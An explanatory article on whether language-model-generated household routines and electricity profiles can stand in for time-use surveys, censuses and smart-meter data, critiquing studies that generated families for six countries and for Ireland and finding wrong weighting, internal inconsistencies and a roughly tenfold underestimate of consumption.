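# Can language models' accounts of household life across countries replace survey data?

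## What household routines are and how they are measured

A household routine is the pattern of daily life in a home: who lives together, what each member does at each hour, and who does which task. Statistical offices have studied routines for decades, mostly by asking people what they did over a day. Governments use the answers to measure unpaid housework and childcare, which do not appear in wage or tax records. Transport planners use them to learn when and why people travel, and energy researchers use them to learn when homes draw power.

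Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce what looks like the same information. A model asked to describe an ordinary Tuesday in a Japanese or Kenyan home will, within seconds, produce a family with names, ages and jobs, and a timetable from waking to bedtime. The description is usually plausible. Whether it can replace asking or observing the people who live in such homes depends on what those methods provide and how well they work, which is less well than one might expect.

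### Counting, asking and metering

Researchers can check generated households against censuses and household surveys, against time-use diaries, and against readings from meters or sensors.

A census shows who lives with whom, but not what a household does at a given time of day, such as seven in the evening. Japan has held one every five years since 1920. The preliminary count for October 2025 was 123.05 million people, 2.5% fewer than in 2020, according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *News Bulletin June 25, 2026* (2026). A census is expensive because officials need a form from every address, which is one reason countries hold them so rarely. It still misses some people, such as those with no fixed address or those who prefer not to deal with officials.

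Household surveys collect more detail by asking fewer people. They work only if those people form a representative sample, meaning that shares in the sample estimate shares in the population within a known margin of error. Whether a sample is representative depends on how the surveyors choose it, not just on its size. For its 2021 time-use survey, the Statistics Bureau of Japan arranged the small census districts in each of the country's 47 prefectures in order and drew some of them with odds that depended on population. Enumerators then visited and listed every household in the chosen districts, which had about 50 households on average. From each list, the bureau chose 12 households by starting at a random point and counting off at a fixed interval. Because the bureau could calculate every household's chance of selection, it could also calculate the margin of error. The bureau reports that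 the survey covered about 190,000 people aged 10 and over.

The people in those households filled in a time-use diary, a respondent's record of all activities over a day. The Japanese version has 96 slots of 15 minutes each (Nagao 2023, *Introducing two different approaches for estimating working hours*). The United Nations' *Guide to Producing Statistics on Time Use* describes the usual design. The day typically starts at 4 a.m., when most people are at home and asleep. For each slot, usually of 5, 10, 15 or 30 minutes, the respondent enters a main activity, and many diaries also ask for a second activity, the place and who else was present. One entry might read "18:10 to 18:40, cooking, also minding a child, at home, with daughter." Because the slots add up to 24 hours, the time reported for main activities can't exceed a day. The diary also shows the order and timing of activities, as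 well as the totals.

Asking people how many hours they spent cooking yesterday or last week is cheaper. But respondents have to add up the time in their heads, the totals may not come to 24 hours, and the answers don't show when each activity took place. Figures from the two methods are usually not comparable, according to the UN Statistics Division's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025), the notes behind an official indicator of unpaid work. A gap between two countries may therefore come entirely from the questionnaire.

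Diaries cost a lot to run. Interviewers have to travel, sometimes return for a second member of the household, and balance their visits across the days of the week. If respondents write in their own words, coders must then assign every entry to a category. The United Nations reports that response rates are also falling. Kenji Ishida (2023), in *Simultaneous Behaviours and Time Use*, drew a random sample from Japan's register of residents and got answers from 19.8% of it, or 495 people. Women, people in their early thirties and people in big cities were more likely to answer. Statisticians can give more weight to the groups that answered less, but they cannot do much if people didn't answer because they were too busy, and how busy people are affects the time use that the survey is trying to measure.

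Even returned diaries contain errors. International figures count only the main activity, so if a woman cooks while minding a child and records the cooking, the childcare is not counted. People may also overreport whatever sounds respectable when an interviewer is present. Some people don't measure their day in hours and minutes. When UNICEF and Malawi's statistical office tested time questions on caregivers in two rural districts in 2017, some gave durations such as "not long" or "a bit", and interviewers had to ask further questions to convert these into minutes. The same caregivers could not say what their children had done on days away from home. Some statistical offices have responded by using longer diary slots, such as 60 minutes in South Africa in 2000 and 30 minutes in Bangladesh in 2021. A generated timetable that puts breakfast at 7:10 in a farming village may be more precise than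 the family's own sense of time.

Meters and sensors don't rely on people's memory. A smart meter logs a home's electricity use at short intervals and costs little to read once installed. But it records only the load, so the analyst has to guess whether it came from an oven or a heater, and cannot see who switched it on or why. Location data from phones have a similar gap. Taniguchi and Ishibashi (2023) point out in *Time use research in the field of transportation planning* that such data lack the traveller's personal details and the purpose of the trip. Both kinds of data are also private, so researchers often cannot get them.

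Sensors and diaries also disagree with each other. Fajzel, Galbraith and colleagues (2023), in *The global human day*, pooled time-use data from around the world and found 9.1 hours of sleep and bedrest per person per day. Wearable devices record 7.5 hours for adults. Part of the difference comes from children, who sleep longer and are not in the wearable data. The rest comes from people recording time lying awake as sleep, which earlier comparisons found adds more than an hour. Mylona and colleagues (2023), in *Social determinants and measurement of adolescent moderate-to-vigorous physical activity*, compared diaries and motion sensors for British 14-year-olds on the same days and found that the two measures of exercise correlated only weakly. A model that gives its invented adults 7.5 hours of sleep would therefore match the wearables but probably fall well short of the diaries, so anyone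 who calls a generated schedule wrong has to say which measurement they are comparing it with.

### Where the surveys run out

*Invisible No More?* (Buvinic and King, 2018) counts 257 major time-use surveys in 88 countries by 2017. European and Latin American countries led the way, and countries in Asia and Africa began in the late 1990s. The UN Statistics Division now lists 96 countries with data from at least one year between 2000 and 2024; the United Nations has 193 member states. Sixty countries supplied data for 2010 to 2014, but only 32 did for 2020 to 2024, when the pandemic forced many statistical offices to cancel or postpone surveys.

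Researchers who want a global picture must estimate figures for countries without usable surveys. Fajzel and colleagues found usable, nationally representative time-use surveys for 58 countries, which hold about 60% of the world's population. For the rest they interpolated, estimating each country's figures from those of other countries in its region. Many of the surveys excluded people below a minimum age, which ranged from 14 to 18, so the team modelled children's time separately, using school enrolment figures, child labour estimates and time-use studies from ten countries. They also graded each survey for quality and assigned its figures an uncertainty of 5, 10 or 20%. Other pooled datasets are similar in size. Data2X's *Time Use Data Shape Better Policies* draws on one with 77 surveys from 50 countries, the oldest from 1965.

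Interpolation is a reasonable way to estimate a global average, because an error in one small country hardly changes it, but it is a poor way to learn about that country. The UN Statistics Division leaves missing values blank instead of interpolating them.

Where survey data are missing, nobody can check a language model's description of household life, because there are no data to compare it with. These gaps are also where a model is most tempting, since a survey takes years and money, while a model can describe a household in any country. Interpolation at least follows a rule that readers can inspect and dispute, whereas they cannot see which neighbouring country, travel blog or novel a model's answer came from.

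Even in countries with good surveys, a language model may be a poor way to fill in the years between them, because it learns from text written in many different years and has no obvious reason to match the figure for any one of them. The Statistics Bureau of Japan (2026) scheduled its latest time-use survey for October 20, 2026, five years after the previous one. Habits can change a lot in that time. According to the Bureau's *2021 Survey on Time Use and Leisure Activities*, the share of people who watched television while doing something else fell from 42.9% in 2016 to 28.0% in 2021, and the share who looked things up on a computer or phone while doing something else rose from 21.5% to 32.4%.

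### Do Spaniards really live late?

Diaries can also contradict common beliefs about a country, such as the belief that Spaniards sleep too little because they eat lunch and dinner late, watch television late and still get up early. The usual explanation for these habits is that General Franco's government moved the clocks forward in 1940 and never moved them back.

José María Martín Olalla, a physicist at the University of Seville, tested the first part of this belief against the national time-use surveys of Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom. All three surveys use diaries divided into 144 ten-minute slots. *Is Spanish time schedule really weird?* (Martín Olalla, 2014) covers only working days and analyses regions rather than countries, because a region's location is more definite. For each region, it gives the median time (half the people are earlier and half later) for activities such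 as getting up, having breakfast, leaving home, starting work, having dinner and going to bed.

By the clock, Spaniards do nearly everything later than Italians and Britons, except for starting work. But Spain keeps the same clock time as Italy while lying about as far west as Britain. The sun takes four minutes to cross one degree of longitude, and Madrid is some 16 degrees west of Rome, so solar noon comes about an hour later in Madrid. When Martín Olalla converts the clock times to solar times, most of the difference disappears. People in the three countries do the same things within half an hour of each other by solar time, and Spaniards are slightly ahead in the morning.

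The later study *Latitudinal trends in human primary activities* (Martín-Olalla, 2017) extends the comparison to 17 European countries, the United States and Canada. European dinner times fall about three hours after sunset in midwinter, within a one-hour band that is 40% narrower than the spread of dinner times by the clock.

This finding has limits. The British diaries date from 2000 and the Spanish and Italian ones from around 2009, and the 19 countries in the later study are, as Martín-Olalla concedes, culturally alike. A median also doesn't show how many people in a region dine two hours earlier or later. Still, the finding could only have come from the diaries. Newspapers in several languages had run stories about Spain's strange hours, and a model trained on them would have learned the clock times more or less correctly, along with a misleading account of what they mean. It can repeat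 the correction today because someone with access to the diaries worked it out and published it.

### What a model does when asked for a schedule

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its developers train it to do this on an enormous body of text, and it learns to assign probabilities to possible continuations. If a user asks for a description of a family's weekday in Osaka and the text so far is "The father leaves for work at", the model gives "7" a high probability, "8" a lower one and "noon" a very low one. The software picks one of the likely tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers also train the model further to give answers that people find helpful, which tends to favour neat, expected answers.

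Both Japan's survey and this procedure sample at random, but the Japanese enumerators drew from a list of real households, while the model draws from its own probabilities for words. A researcher who runs the prompt 10,000 times can estimate very precisely what the model tends to write about families in Osaka, but that precision does not extend to how families there actually live.

How often people write about an activity does not match how often they do it. Many people reheat rice and eat it alone on any given evening, but hardly anyone writes about it. People who post about their morning routines are usually proud of them. Guidebooks and language textbooks often describe a country's typical family, and later books copy earlier ones, so the same household of a father, a mother and two children can appear in the training text many thousands of times. Some countries have also produced far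 more text than others, and some text about a country's daily life was written for foreigners, who want to read about what is different there.

A model may nevertheless learn a good deal about household life from text. Suppose that of every 100 households in a town, 40 have dinner at seven, 25 at eight and 20 at six, while 15 do not eat together at all. A model might learn that a practice exists, such as having no common dinner. It might learn the modal (most common) answer, which is seven o'clock, or it might learn the full distribution. The first two are enough for some purposes, but only the distribution can replace a survey. If the model has learned only the modal answer and an energy planner asks it to describe 100 households, all 100 will cook for seven o'clock, and the planner will expect a peak two and a half times too high. Reading the descriptions one at a time would not reveal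 the error, because each would look reasonable on its own.

Even correct shares for each question may not be enough. A marginal distribution describes how a single variable, such as household size, is spread over a population, while a joint distribution describes how several variables occur together. A model could produce the right number of people over 75 and the right number of people living alone, but place the older people in large families and the students in single flats. Planners using such data would direct home care to the wrong households.

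Researchers usually get variety from a model through persona prompting. They write a persona, a description of a person by age, sex, country, job and so on, put it into the prompt, and ask the model to answer as that person would. A model answering this way is called a synthetic respondent, and a set of synthetic respondents is often called a silicon sample. Persona prompting produces more variety than repeatedly asking for "a Japanese family", though generated answers often still vary less than real ones, a fault known as under-dispersion. The researcher also needs a source for the mix of personas. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) took their personas from real respondents to Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey. They state that the exercise does not test whether a model can reproduce the make-up of the European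 population, since the survey had already set the proportions of groups such as pensioners and students.

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of validity for generated answers, each with its own statistical measures. Predictive validity means the generated answers match the ones the same individuals gave. Distributional validity means the generated data have the right average, spread and shape. Substantive validity means they preserve the relationships a study is about, such as differences between countries or age groups.

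A model can succeed in one sense and fail in another. It could get most individuals wrong and still produce the right spread of dinner times if its errors cancelled out, which would be enough for the energy planner. It could also put dinner an hour too early in every country but keep the countries in the correct order, which might be enough for someone who only wants to know where people eat latest. In a country that has never had a survey, though, a researcher would first have to decide which personas to write and how many of each, and a model's skill at answering in character does not provide that information.

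## Families and daily schedules generated for six countries

Energy researchers need records of household electricity use to test software that forecasts demand or decides when to charge a battery, but such records are scarce because they are private. In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Language Models for Household Energy Modeling*, Takrouri, Cuadrado and Takáč (2025) tried to get around the shortage by having language models invent households. They chose the United States, Japan, India, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil to cover a range of cultures and climates. For each country, they asked five models to make up families, the weather, and an hour-by-hour schedule for every family member, with the electricity each activity would use. They use "knowledge distillation" to mean extracting what a model has learned about how people live.

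### From a country's name to a year of electricity

The researchers gave a model the name of a country and asked for five "unique family types". They told it to create these "based on cultural norms", to avoid duplicates within a country and to provide "a diverse set of families". They suggested nuclear, extended, single-parent and joint families (a joint family is several related couples and their children under one roof). They also supplied a template for the answer with two families, one of three members and one of four. This gave 30 families per model, five for each of six countries.

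The model generated weather in two stages. For each season, it first gave a minimum and maximum for temperature, humidity, sunshine and wind, and then filled in 24 hourly values for a day in that season. As an alternative, the researchers downloaded a typical meteorological year for each country's capital, which is a standard set of hourly weather data meant to represent an ordinary year in one place.

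In the fourth and last stage, the model received a family, a season, the day's weather and either "weekday" or "weekend". It had to return 24 activities for each person, each with its energy use in kilowatt-hours (kWh), plus heating and cooling for the home. The researchers required that anyone out of the house use no electricity, that nobody sleep more than eight hours, and that no other activity run for more than three hours at a stretch.

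Each model generated 240 schedules, one for each combination of thirty families, four seasons and two kinds of day, or 480 with both sources of weather. The researchers combined these into a year using each country's weekends and public holidays, so a household's year consists of eight different days. The schedules are therefore under-dispersed even within a single household. Every winter weekday is the same, down to the hour of the afternoon snack, whereas in a real family someone falls ill, works late or forgets the shopping.

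Llama-3.1-405B, the larger of two Meta models in the test, did best and took eight hours and ten minutes to generate its 240 schedules. Phi-4, a much smaller Microsoft model, took about two and a half hours, but it sometimes listed "Parents" and "Grandparents" instead of naming each person. DeepSeek-R1 completed only 42 schedules, and QwQ-32B-Preview never produced usable hourly weather. All five models date from 2024 or January 2025, and current ones would have little trouble with the format.

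### The families

The researchers print two sample types for each country, all from Llama-3.1-405B.

| Country | Sample family types |
|---|---|
| United States | A blended family, with stepchildren; a mother raising two children alone |
| Japan | A nuclear family; parents, two children and two grandparents |
| India | A joint family; relatives who share a home with a servant |
| Sweden | An unmarried couple with two children; a family with a foster child |
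| United Arab Emirates | A husband with more than one wife; parents, two children and a domestic worker |
| Brazil | Four generations, including a great-grandmother; parents with one adopted and one biological child |

Takrouri and colleagues write that the unmarried Swedish couple reflects Sweden's acceptance of such partnerships and that the adopted Brazilian child reflects acceptance of adoption. The first interpretation is reasonable, but the second is doubtful because people adopt and foster children in many countries. Few readers would have noticed if someone had swapped the Swedish foster family with the Brazilian adoptive one. A model that has to produce five different types of family, each suited to the country's culture, will tend to produce whatever people associate with that country. An ordinary household that looks much the same in Osaka, Malmö and Chicago does not fit that request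 well, even if many people live in one.

The types also change from run to run. The Indian joint family appears twice in the paper, once with nine members, including a grandfather and grandmother, and once with seven members and no grandparents. Either family could exist, but whether the total includes electricity for two more people depends on which version the software happened to generate.

### A winter weekday in Sweden

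The most complete example is a winter weekday for a Swedish single mother and her son. The electricity column gives the total for each hour, including heating.

| Hour starting | Mother | Son | Electricity (kWh per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 to 05:00 | Sleeping | Sleeping | 0.34 |
| 06:00 | Waking up | Waking up | 0.7 |
| 07:00 | Breakfast | Breakfast | 0.9 |
| 08:00 | Getting ready | Getting ready | 0.7 |
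| 09:00 | Commuting | School | 0.3 |
| 10:00 and 11:00 | Working | School | 0.3 |
| 12:00 | Lunch | Lunch | 0.3 |
| 13:00 and 14:00 | Working | School | 0.3 |
| 15:00 | Commuting | Commuting | 0.5 |
| 16:00 | Snack | Snack | 0.7 |
| 17:00 | Helping son with homework | Doing homework | 0.8 |
| 18:00 | Dinner | Dinner | 1.0 |
| 19:00 and 20:00 | Relaxing | Relaxing | 0.8 |
| 21:00 | Relaxing | Relaxing | 0.7 |
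| 22:00 | Preparing for bed | Preparing for bed | 0.5 |
| 23:00 | Sleeping | Sleeping | 0.34 |

The day looks normal at first glance. The home uses 12.3 kWh, including 8.4 kWh for heating, and consumption falls when the two people go out and rises when they return.

The schedule looks odd on a second reading. The mother works for four hours. Some people do, but the three-hour rule probably contributed, since with one lunch break nobody can work more than six hours unless the model labels part of the job as something else. The family eats dinner at six, but nobody cooks, washes up, shops or does laundry. The 0.3 kWh that each person uses at dinner may be meant to cover the cooking, but a time-use diary would show who cooked and for how long.

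The Swedish family's day also contains little that is recognizably Swedish. To show the models the right format, the researchers included an example in the prompt, with what they call dummy data for an American foster family in winter. Both families have dinner at 18:00, with each person using 0.3 kWh, and sleep at 0.02 kWh an hour. Both homes also have midnight heating labeled "Nighttime-Heating-Maintaining-warmth" and set at 0.3 kWh. The six o'clock dinner may reflect something the model learned about Sweden, or the model may have copied it from the American example. The researchers could have tested this by moving dinner in the example to eight o'clock and running the prompt again, since the schedule alone isn't enough to tell.

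### Errors, corrections and "expected cultural norms"

Takrouri and colleagues looked for mistakes in the schedules. In an early one, a father was helping his son with homework during the same hour that the son was playing video games. They added a line to the prompt saying that if a father helps with homework, the son's activity must also involve homework, and the activities then matched. In a later American schedule, a mother helps her son while he does his homework, and the model assigned 0.1 kWh to each of them. The researchers could not tell whether it had split the electricity for one room between two people or counted it twice.

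Another error remained after the changes: home electricity use was still counted for people who were out. For a joint family in Japan in autumn, Llama-3.3-70B, the smaller Meta model, counted 0.20 kWh at home for the father's lunch while he was at work. The researchers present this as an occasional slip, but the sample schedule they print for an American family of four, from the model they rated best, has the same error on a larger scale. The father leaves for work and the two children for school at eight, yet the schedule gives each of them 0.7 kWh of electricity use at home between nine and three. The total, 2.1 kWh, is about a fifth of everything the family uses apart from heating, and it breaks the prompt's rule that people who are out use none.

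A reader can catch all these mistakes without knowing anything about Japan or the United States. A boy cannot do homework and play video games at once, and a man at the office cannot switch on the kettle at home. A short program could find most such cases. But if the model had put dinner in Sweden an hour too late, the schedule would still have been consistent, and nobody could have found the error without data on when Swedes eat.

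Takrouri and colleagues compared the generated weather with meteorological data. Early outputs had too much sunshine, and in one Indian summer the day was hottest at ten in the morning. The researchers told the models that temperatures peak in the afternoon, but this helped in only some cases. Their printed sample of a winter day in the United States has direct sunlight at one in the morning, the strongest sun at seven, and 160 watts per square metre at nine in the evening under the label "No-Sun". They advise using meteorological data wherever it exists.

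The researchers made no such comparison for family life. The paper describes the outputs as "validated against expected cultural norms", but for this step the researchers name no census, time-use survey or panel of Swedes or Brazilians. The expectations must have been their own. That is a weak test even with careful judges, because people who have read the same descriptions of Sweden as the model will find its account convincing. For Japan at least, the diaries with 96 slots a day would have been an obvious comparison.

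The researchers made one comparison with real buildings, using energy signatures, which plot a home's total electricity use against the outdoor temperature and can reveal problems such as poor insulation. They drew signatures for five generated families in India and five in Japan, and another for 17 buildings in a public dataset from the CityLearn Challenge 2022. They say the comparison illustrates how closely their data match real consumption, but they don't quantify the match, so readers have to judge it from the plots.

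According to *The CityLearn Challenge 2022* (Nweye, Nagy and colleagues, 2023), the 17 buildings are single-family houses in one neighbourhood in Fontana, California. The neighbourhood is a "zero net energy" development that engineers had studied to see how many solar panels and batteries the grid could take. Because the dataset has no households in India or Japan, a close match between one of these houses and a joint family generated for Delhi would, if anything, be a reason to doubt the generated data.

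Even a dataset from Delhi would have tested little about culture this way, because an energy signature depends mostly on temperature. Any schedule that heats the home when it is cold and cools it when it is hot will give a curve of roughly the right shape. The plot also combines the electricity use of everyone in the house. In the American sample, the mother does the chores, cooks dinner and cleans up, while the father comes home, relaxes and helps with the homework. Swapping their schedules would not change the curve. The generated signatures also provide no information about insulation, since the researchers told the models nothing about the size of the home or how it was built.

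A newer project with a similar design has been checked even less, although its aims are more modest. In *Simulating the Resident*, Jüttner and Buchmann (2026) want to study the security and privacy of smart lamps, locks and thermostats without watching anyone at home. A model first writes a short profile of each resident, then a story of the morning with exact times, and then turns the story into a list of commands that real devices could carry out. A further stage would update the profiles from one day to the next. They tried the first three stages once, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to simulate two people in a small flat on a German winter morning between six and ten. Bob, who works in an office, turns on the bedroom lamp at 6:00 to get dressed quickly, and his commands are bunched together before he leaves, while Alice, who works from home, uses her devices steadily through the morning.

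The list matched the story and contained only devices and commands that existed. But the researchers had told the model that it was winter and that Bob gets up at six and leaves by 8:30, so this mostly confirms that the model followed its instructions. Jüttner and Buchmann acknowledge that they have not established that the routines resemble real ones, and they suspect that irregular and forgetful behaviour at home may be missing. They also have not yet run the commands on physical devices. Still, someone who wants to record a lamp's network traffic only needs the lamp to go on at a believable time, and does not need to know how many Germans get up at six.

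### Five types at a fifth each

The six-country dataset has another problem that better schedules would not fix. It has the same number of schedules for each of a country's five family types, so a plain average gives each type a weight of 20%.

That is far from the truth for Japan. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *2025（令和７）年 国民生活基礎調査の結果を公表します* (2026) describes a survey that approached about 300,000 households in June 2025 and tabulated about 188,000 of them. In that survey, people living alone made up 35.4% of households and couples on their own 24.7%. Three-generation households made up 3.1%, down from 15.3% in 1986.

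Neither of the two most common types appears among the families the paper describes, for Japan or any other country. Every family whose members the researchers list has at least one son or daughter. They name only two or three types per country, so the rest may include a childless couple. The rest probably don't include anyone living alone, since the researchers asked for families and showed the model a template with three and four members.

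The three-generation family does appear, and Takrouri and colleagues take it to highlight "the tradition of including elders in the household". Not many people in Japan still follow this tradition. In 1986, 46.7% of Japanese people aged 65 and over lived with a married son or daughter and that child's spouse. By 2025 the figure was 6.3%, while 23.2% lived alone and 40.7% lived in a couple-only household. The decades of writing about Japan that a model learns from would include many descriptions of the older arrangement.

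The American samples show a similar pattern. Married couples made up 47% of households in the United States in 2025, down from 66% in 1975, according to *Married couples comprise fewer than half of households*, a local news report by Gettysburg Connection on Census Bureau estimates. The researchers name three of the five American family types: nuclear, blended and single-parent. If the adults in the first two are married and the three types are equally common, married couples would make up two thirds of households, close to their share in 1975. The two unnamed types might change this.

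To see how equal weights affect an average, suppose a model had produced one household for each of Japan's five main official types. The three-generation family in the table has six members, as in the paper, and the other sizes are assumptions.

| Household type | People | Equal weight | Official share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 20% | 35.4% |
| Couple only | 2 | 20% | 24.7% |
| Couple with unmarried children | 4 | 20% | 24.3% |
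| Single parent with unmarried children | 2 | 20% | 6.7% |
| Three generations | 6 | 20% | 3.1% |

With equal weights, the average household has (1 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 6) / 5 = 3.0 people. With the official shares, the sum of size times share is 35.4 + 49.4 + 97.2 + 13.4 + 18.6 = 214.0. The five shares add up to 94.2%, because the ministry classifies the remaining 5.7% of households as "other" and the figures are rounded, so the weighted average is 214.0 / 94.2 = 2.27 people. The true average is 2.17. The invented households were nearly good enough for estimating average size, and almost all of the error came from weighting them equally.

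The difference affects estimates of electricity demand. In the Swedish schedule, each person uses about 2 kWh a day, excluding heating. At that rate, an extra 0.73 people per household adds about 1.5 kWh a day. Across Japan's 55 million households, a planner who used equal weights would overestimate daily demand by about 80 million kWh.

This example is a favorable case. If a model leaves out people living alone and couples on their own, as the published samples do, weighting by official shares no longer helps, because there are no such households to weight. Weighting the three remaining types by their shares gives an average of 129.2 / 34.1 = 3.8 people, almost exactly the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's figure of 3.81 for households with a child. Such a set of families might therefore represent Japanese homes with children quite well, but those are only 16.7% of Japanese homes.

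Households with the same label can also differ. Japan has 13.4 million households of a couple and their unmarried children, but only 7.2 million of these include a child under 18. In the rest, the children are adults who still live at home, so a schedule that includes help with homework would not fit. In the generated nuclear family, the father and child are out at midday on a weekday, which leaves only the mother at home using electricity. But 81.2% of Japanese mothers in households with children had a job in 2025, up from 56.7% in 2004. Many of them work part-time and may well be at home at noon, so the schedule is possible, but it would be strange to repeat it every weekday of the year.

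The simulation also doesn't capture how household types vary by place. When the researchers used real weather, they used the capital's, so all their Japanese families live in Tokyo's climate. Three-generation households make up 0.9% of all households in Tokyo, the lowest share of any prefecture, and 11.5% in Yamagata, in the colder north, the highest. A large family in Yamagata probably needs much more heating than the same family would in Tokyo, and a national average based on Tokyo's weather leaves out that difference.

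Takrouri and colleagues asked for diverse households, not representative ones. They meant the data for "scenario-based energy optimization", and an engineer can test whether a battery controller copes with a family of six without knowing how many such families exist. It is also fine to include as many rare households as common ones. Statistical offices often draw extra people from small groups to have enough of them to study, then give them less weight in the national totals. But an average taken without weights can be misleading, and this mistake is easy to make when a file is labelled with a country's name. The researchers themselves suggest using the data to design subsidies and regulations. Even for testing a controller, a set with no one-person homes would be an odd choice in a country where more than a third of households consist of one person.

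Much of this would be easy to correct for countries with good statistics. A researcher could ask a model for days in the life of each official household type, weight them by the published shares and compare the result with records. Japan's Ministry of the Environment tabulates energy use by household type, and whether anyone is home during the day on weekdays, in *令和５年度 家庭部門のCO2排出実態統計調査 資料編（確報値）* (2025).

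## Generated Irish households compared with smart-meter readings

*WattCouncil* (Takrouri, Cuadrado and Takac, 2026), from the researchers behind the six-country dataset, compares generated Irish households with meter readings from real ones. As with that dataset, one model writes the families and their routines, but other models now check each draft, and a further model accepts or rejects it.

### Six models with fixed roles

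The generator goes through much the same steps as in the earlier project, from household to weather to hourly schedule.

| Role | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Writes each draft |
| Cultural auditor | Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Checks the household and its routine against the country's social norms |
| Physical auditor | Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Checks the numbers and whether they make physical sense |
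| Controller | Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | Decides what happens to the draft |
| Editor | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Corrects part of a draft |
| Approver | Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral) | Checks the editor's corrections |

Each auditor rates the problems in a draft as low, medium or high. The cultural auditor does not check the weather. The controller reads the ratings and can accept the draft, send it to the editor, or make the generator start again with instructions on what to change. In the published run, generating a weekday and a weekend day in each season for one household took 52 calls to the models and just over nine minutes. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones are now available.

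### The homes in the Irish trial

The readings come from a trial in 2009 and 2010. The Irish regulator wanted to know how smart meters affect people's electricity use before deciding on a national rollout (Commission for Energy Regulation, *CER Smart Metering Project*, 2012). The dataset is one of the few that combine half-hourly meter readings with phone interviews about the same households' members, homes and appliances.

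*Characterising Domestic Electricity Consumption Patterns by Dwelling and Occupant Socio-economic Variables* (McLoughlin, Duffy and Conlon, 2012) describes how the organisers split a population of 345,645 households into six bands by yearly consumption, drew homes at random, and then adjusted the sample to make it more representative. The Irish sample is therefore a much better basis for comparison than the 17 Californian houses in the earlier study.

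The smart-meter readings are an imperfect benchmark. They are more than 15 years old, dating from when about half the homes in the trial had a desktop computer. From January 2010, the organisers also tested new tariffs and other incentives on most of the households, which reduced consumption, as Silicon Republic reported. Takrouri and colleagues used readings from the whole period, so their spring figures come entirely from months when the regulator was encouraging people to use less.

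The researchers picked five common groups, with 627 homes in all, from the trial's 4,232 residential customers. They defined the groups by the number of people, the type of house and whether any children under 15 lived there. For each group they generated households with ten work patterns in four seasons, each with five versions of the weather, which gave 1,000 daily profiles (5 × 10 × 4 × 5).

For each group and season, the researchers then averaged the 50 generated profiles into one 24-hour curve and compared it with the average curve of the real homes. This average counts the ten work patterns equally, however common each is in Ireland. The researchers could probably have weighted the patterns more realistically, because the trial's survey, according to ISSDA, the Irish archive that distributes the data, asked how many adults were at home during the day.

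### Right hours, wrong amounts

The comparison uses two main measures. The first is Pearson's correlation, which shows whether two curves rise and fall together. With g for the generated use in an hour, m for the metered use, and ḡ and m̄ for their averages over the day, it is

r = Σ(g − ḡ)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(g − ḡ)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

A value of 1 means that the curves move in exact proportion, and 0 means that a straight line fitted to one does not help predict the other. The second measure, the mean absolute percentage error, is the average gap between the generated and real figures across the 24 hours, with each hour's gap expressed as a percentage of the real figure, regardless of direction.

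| Household | Real homes | Correlation, by season | Percentage error, by season |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, bungalow | 171 | 0.61 to 0.67 | 62 to 73% |
| Two adults, terraced house | 173 | 0.69 to 0.79 | 74 to 80% |
| Three people including children, semi-detached house | 80 | 0.57 to 0.68 | 86 to 89% |
| Three adults, detached house | 90 | 0.69 to 0.84 | 90 to 92% |
| Four people including children, detached house | 113 | 0.64 to 0.75 | 91 to 94% |

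The best correlation in the study, 0.838, is for the three adults in autumn, yet the same curve has a percentage error of 90%. The following five hours of an invented day, with roughly the same correlation and error, show how both can be true.

| Time | Real use (kWh) | Generated use (kWh) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 90% |
| 08:00 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 88% |
| 13:00 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 95% |
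| 18:00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 22:00 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 87% |

Generated and metered electricity use are both lowest at 3 a.m. and highest at 6 p.m., and the correlation between them is 0.85 (0.035 / √(0.0050 × 0.34)). But generated use averages 0.06 kWh, compared with 0.60 kWh in the meter readings, and the average error is 90%.

Multiplying every generated figure by ten reduces the average error to 20% but leaves the correlation at 0.85, because the numerator and denominator of the correlation formula both grow tenfold. A correlation therefore can't show whether the generated households use a realistic amount of electricity.

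### How much electricity the generated homes use

The generated homes very probably used too little energy, although the percentage error ignores the sign and so doesn't show this directly. A curve that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%, but one that is too high can be. All 20 errors are below 100%, and they cluster just under it as the households get larger. The same team's earlier families also suggest an underestimate. At the Swedish family's rate of about 2 kWh per person a day, excluding heating, three people would use 6 kWh a day, well below what three Irish adults use.

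That real figure can be estimated from the published errors. For the three adults in autumn, the average gap was 0.525 kWh an hour. If this is 90% of real use, the real homes used about 0.58 kWh an hour, or 14 kWh a day. This is close to the average for the whole trial, which McLoughlin and colleagues found to be 2,261 kWh over six months, or 12.3 kWh a day. On this estimate, the generated home used about 1.4 kWh a day, little more than a fridge-freezer uses.

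A mix-up of units would not explain the tenfold error. The meters recorded kWh per half hour, as The Research Perspective's *Manifest* (2012) specifies, and the generated schedules use whole hours, so confusing the two would produce only a twofold error.

More strangely, the generated figures reverse the pattern across groups. By the same estimate, real use in autumn rises from about 7 kWh a day for a person living alone to nearly 17 for the family of four, while generated use falls from 2.6 kWh to 1.2. In the trial, adults living with children used 1,084 kWh more over six months than people living alone, even after McLoughlin and colleagues allowed for the number of bedrooms and other differences. It seems unlikely that a model trained on so much text about family life would have learned that four people use half as much electricity as one.

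The totals look more like one person's electricity use than a household's. Perhaps the software averaged the use of each family's members instead of adding it up. This is only a guess, but it could be checked in the public code. Even if it is right, adding up the members' use would bring the family of four to just under 5 kWh a day, which is still about 70% too low.

Takrouri and colleagues attribute the gap to physical details they left out, such as insulation, the efficiency of heating systems and the power ratings of appliances. Missing appliances may also contribute. In a side experiment on the weather, they gave a family of four a washing machine, dishwasher, oven, refrigerator, television and microwave, but no tumble dryer, electric shower or immersion heater. Each of those three was in more than two thirds of the homes in the trial. Homes with a tumble dryer used about 2 kWh a day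 more than otherwise similar homes without one, which is more than the generated home with three adults seems to have used in total.

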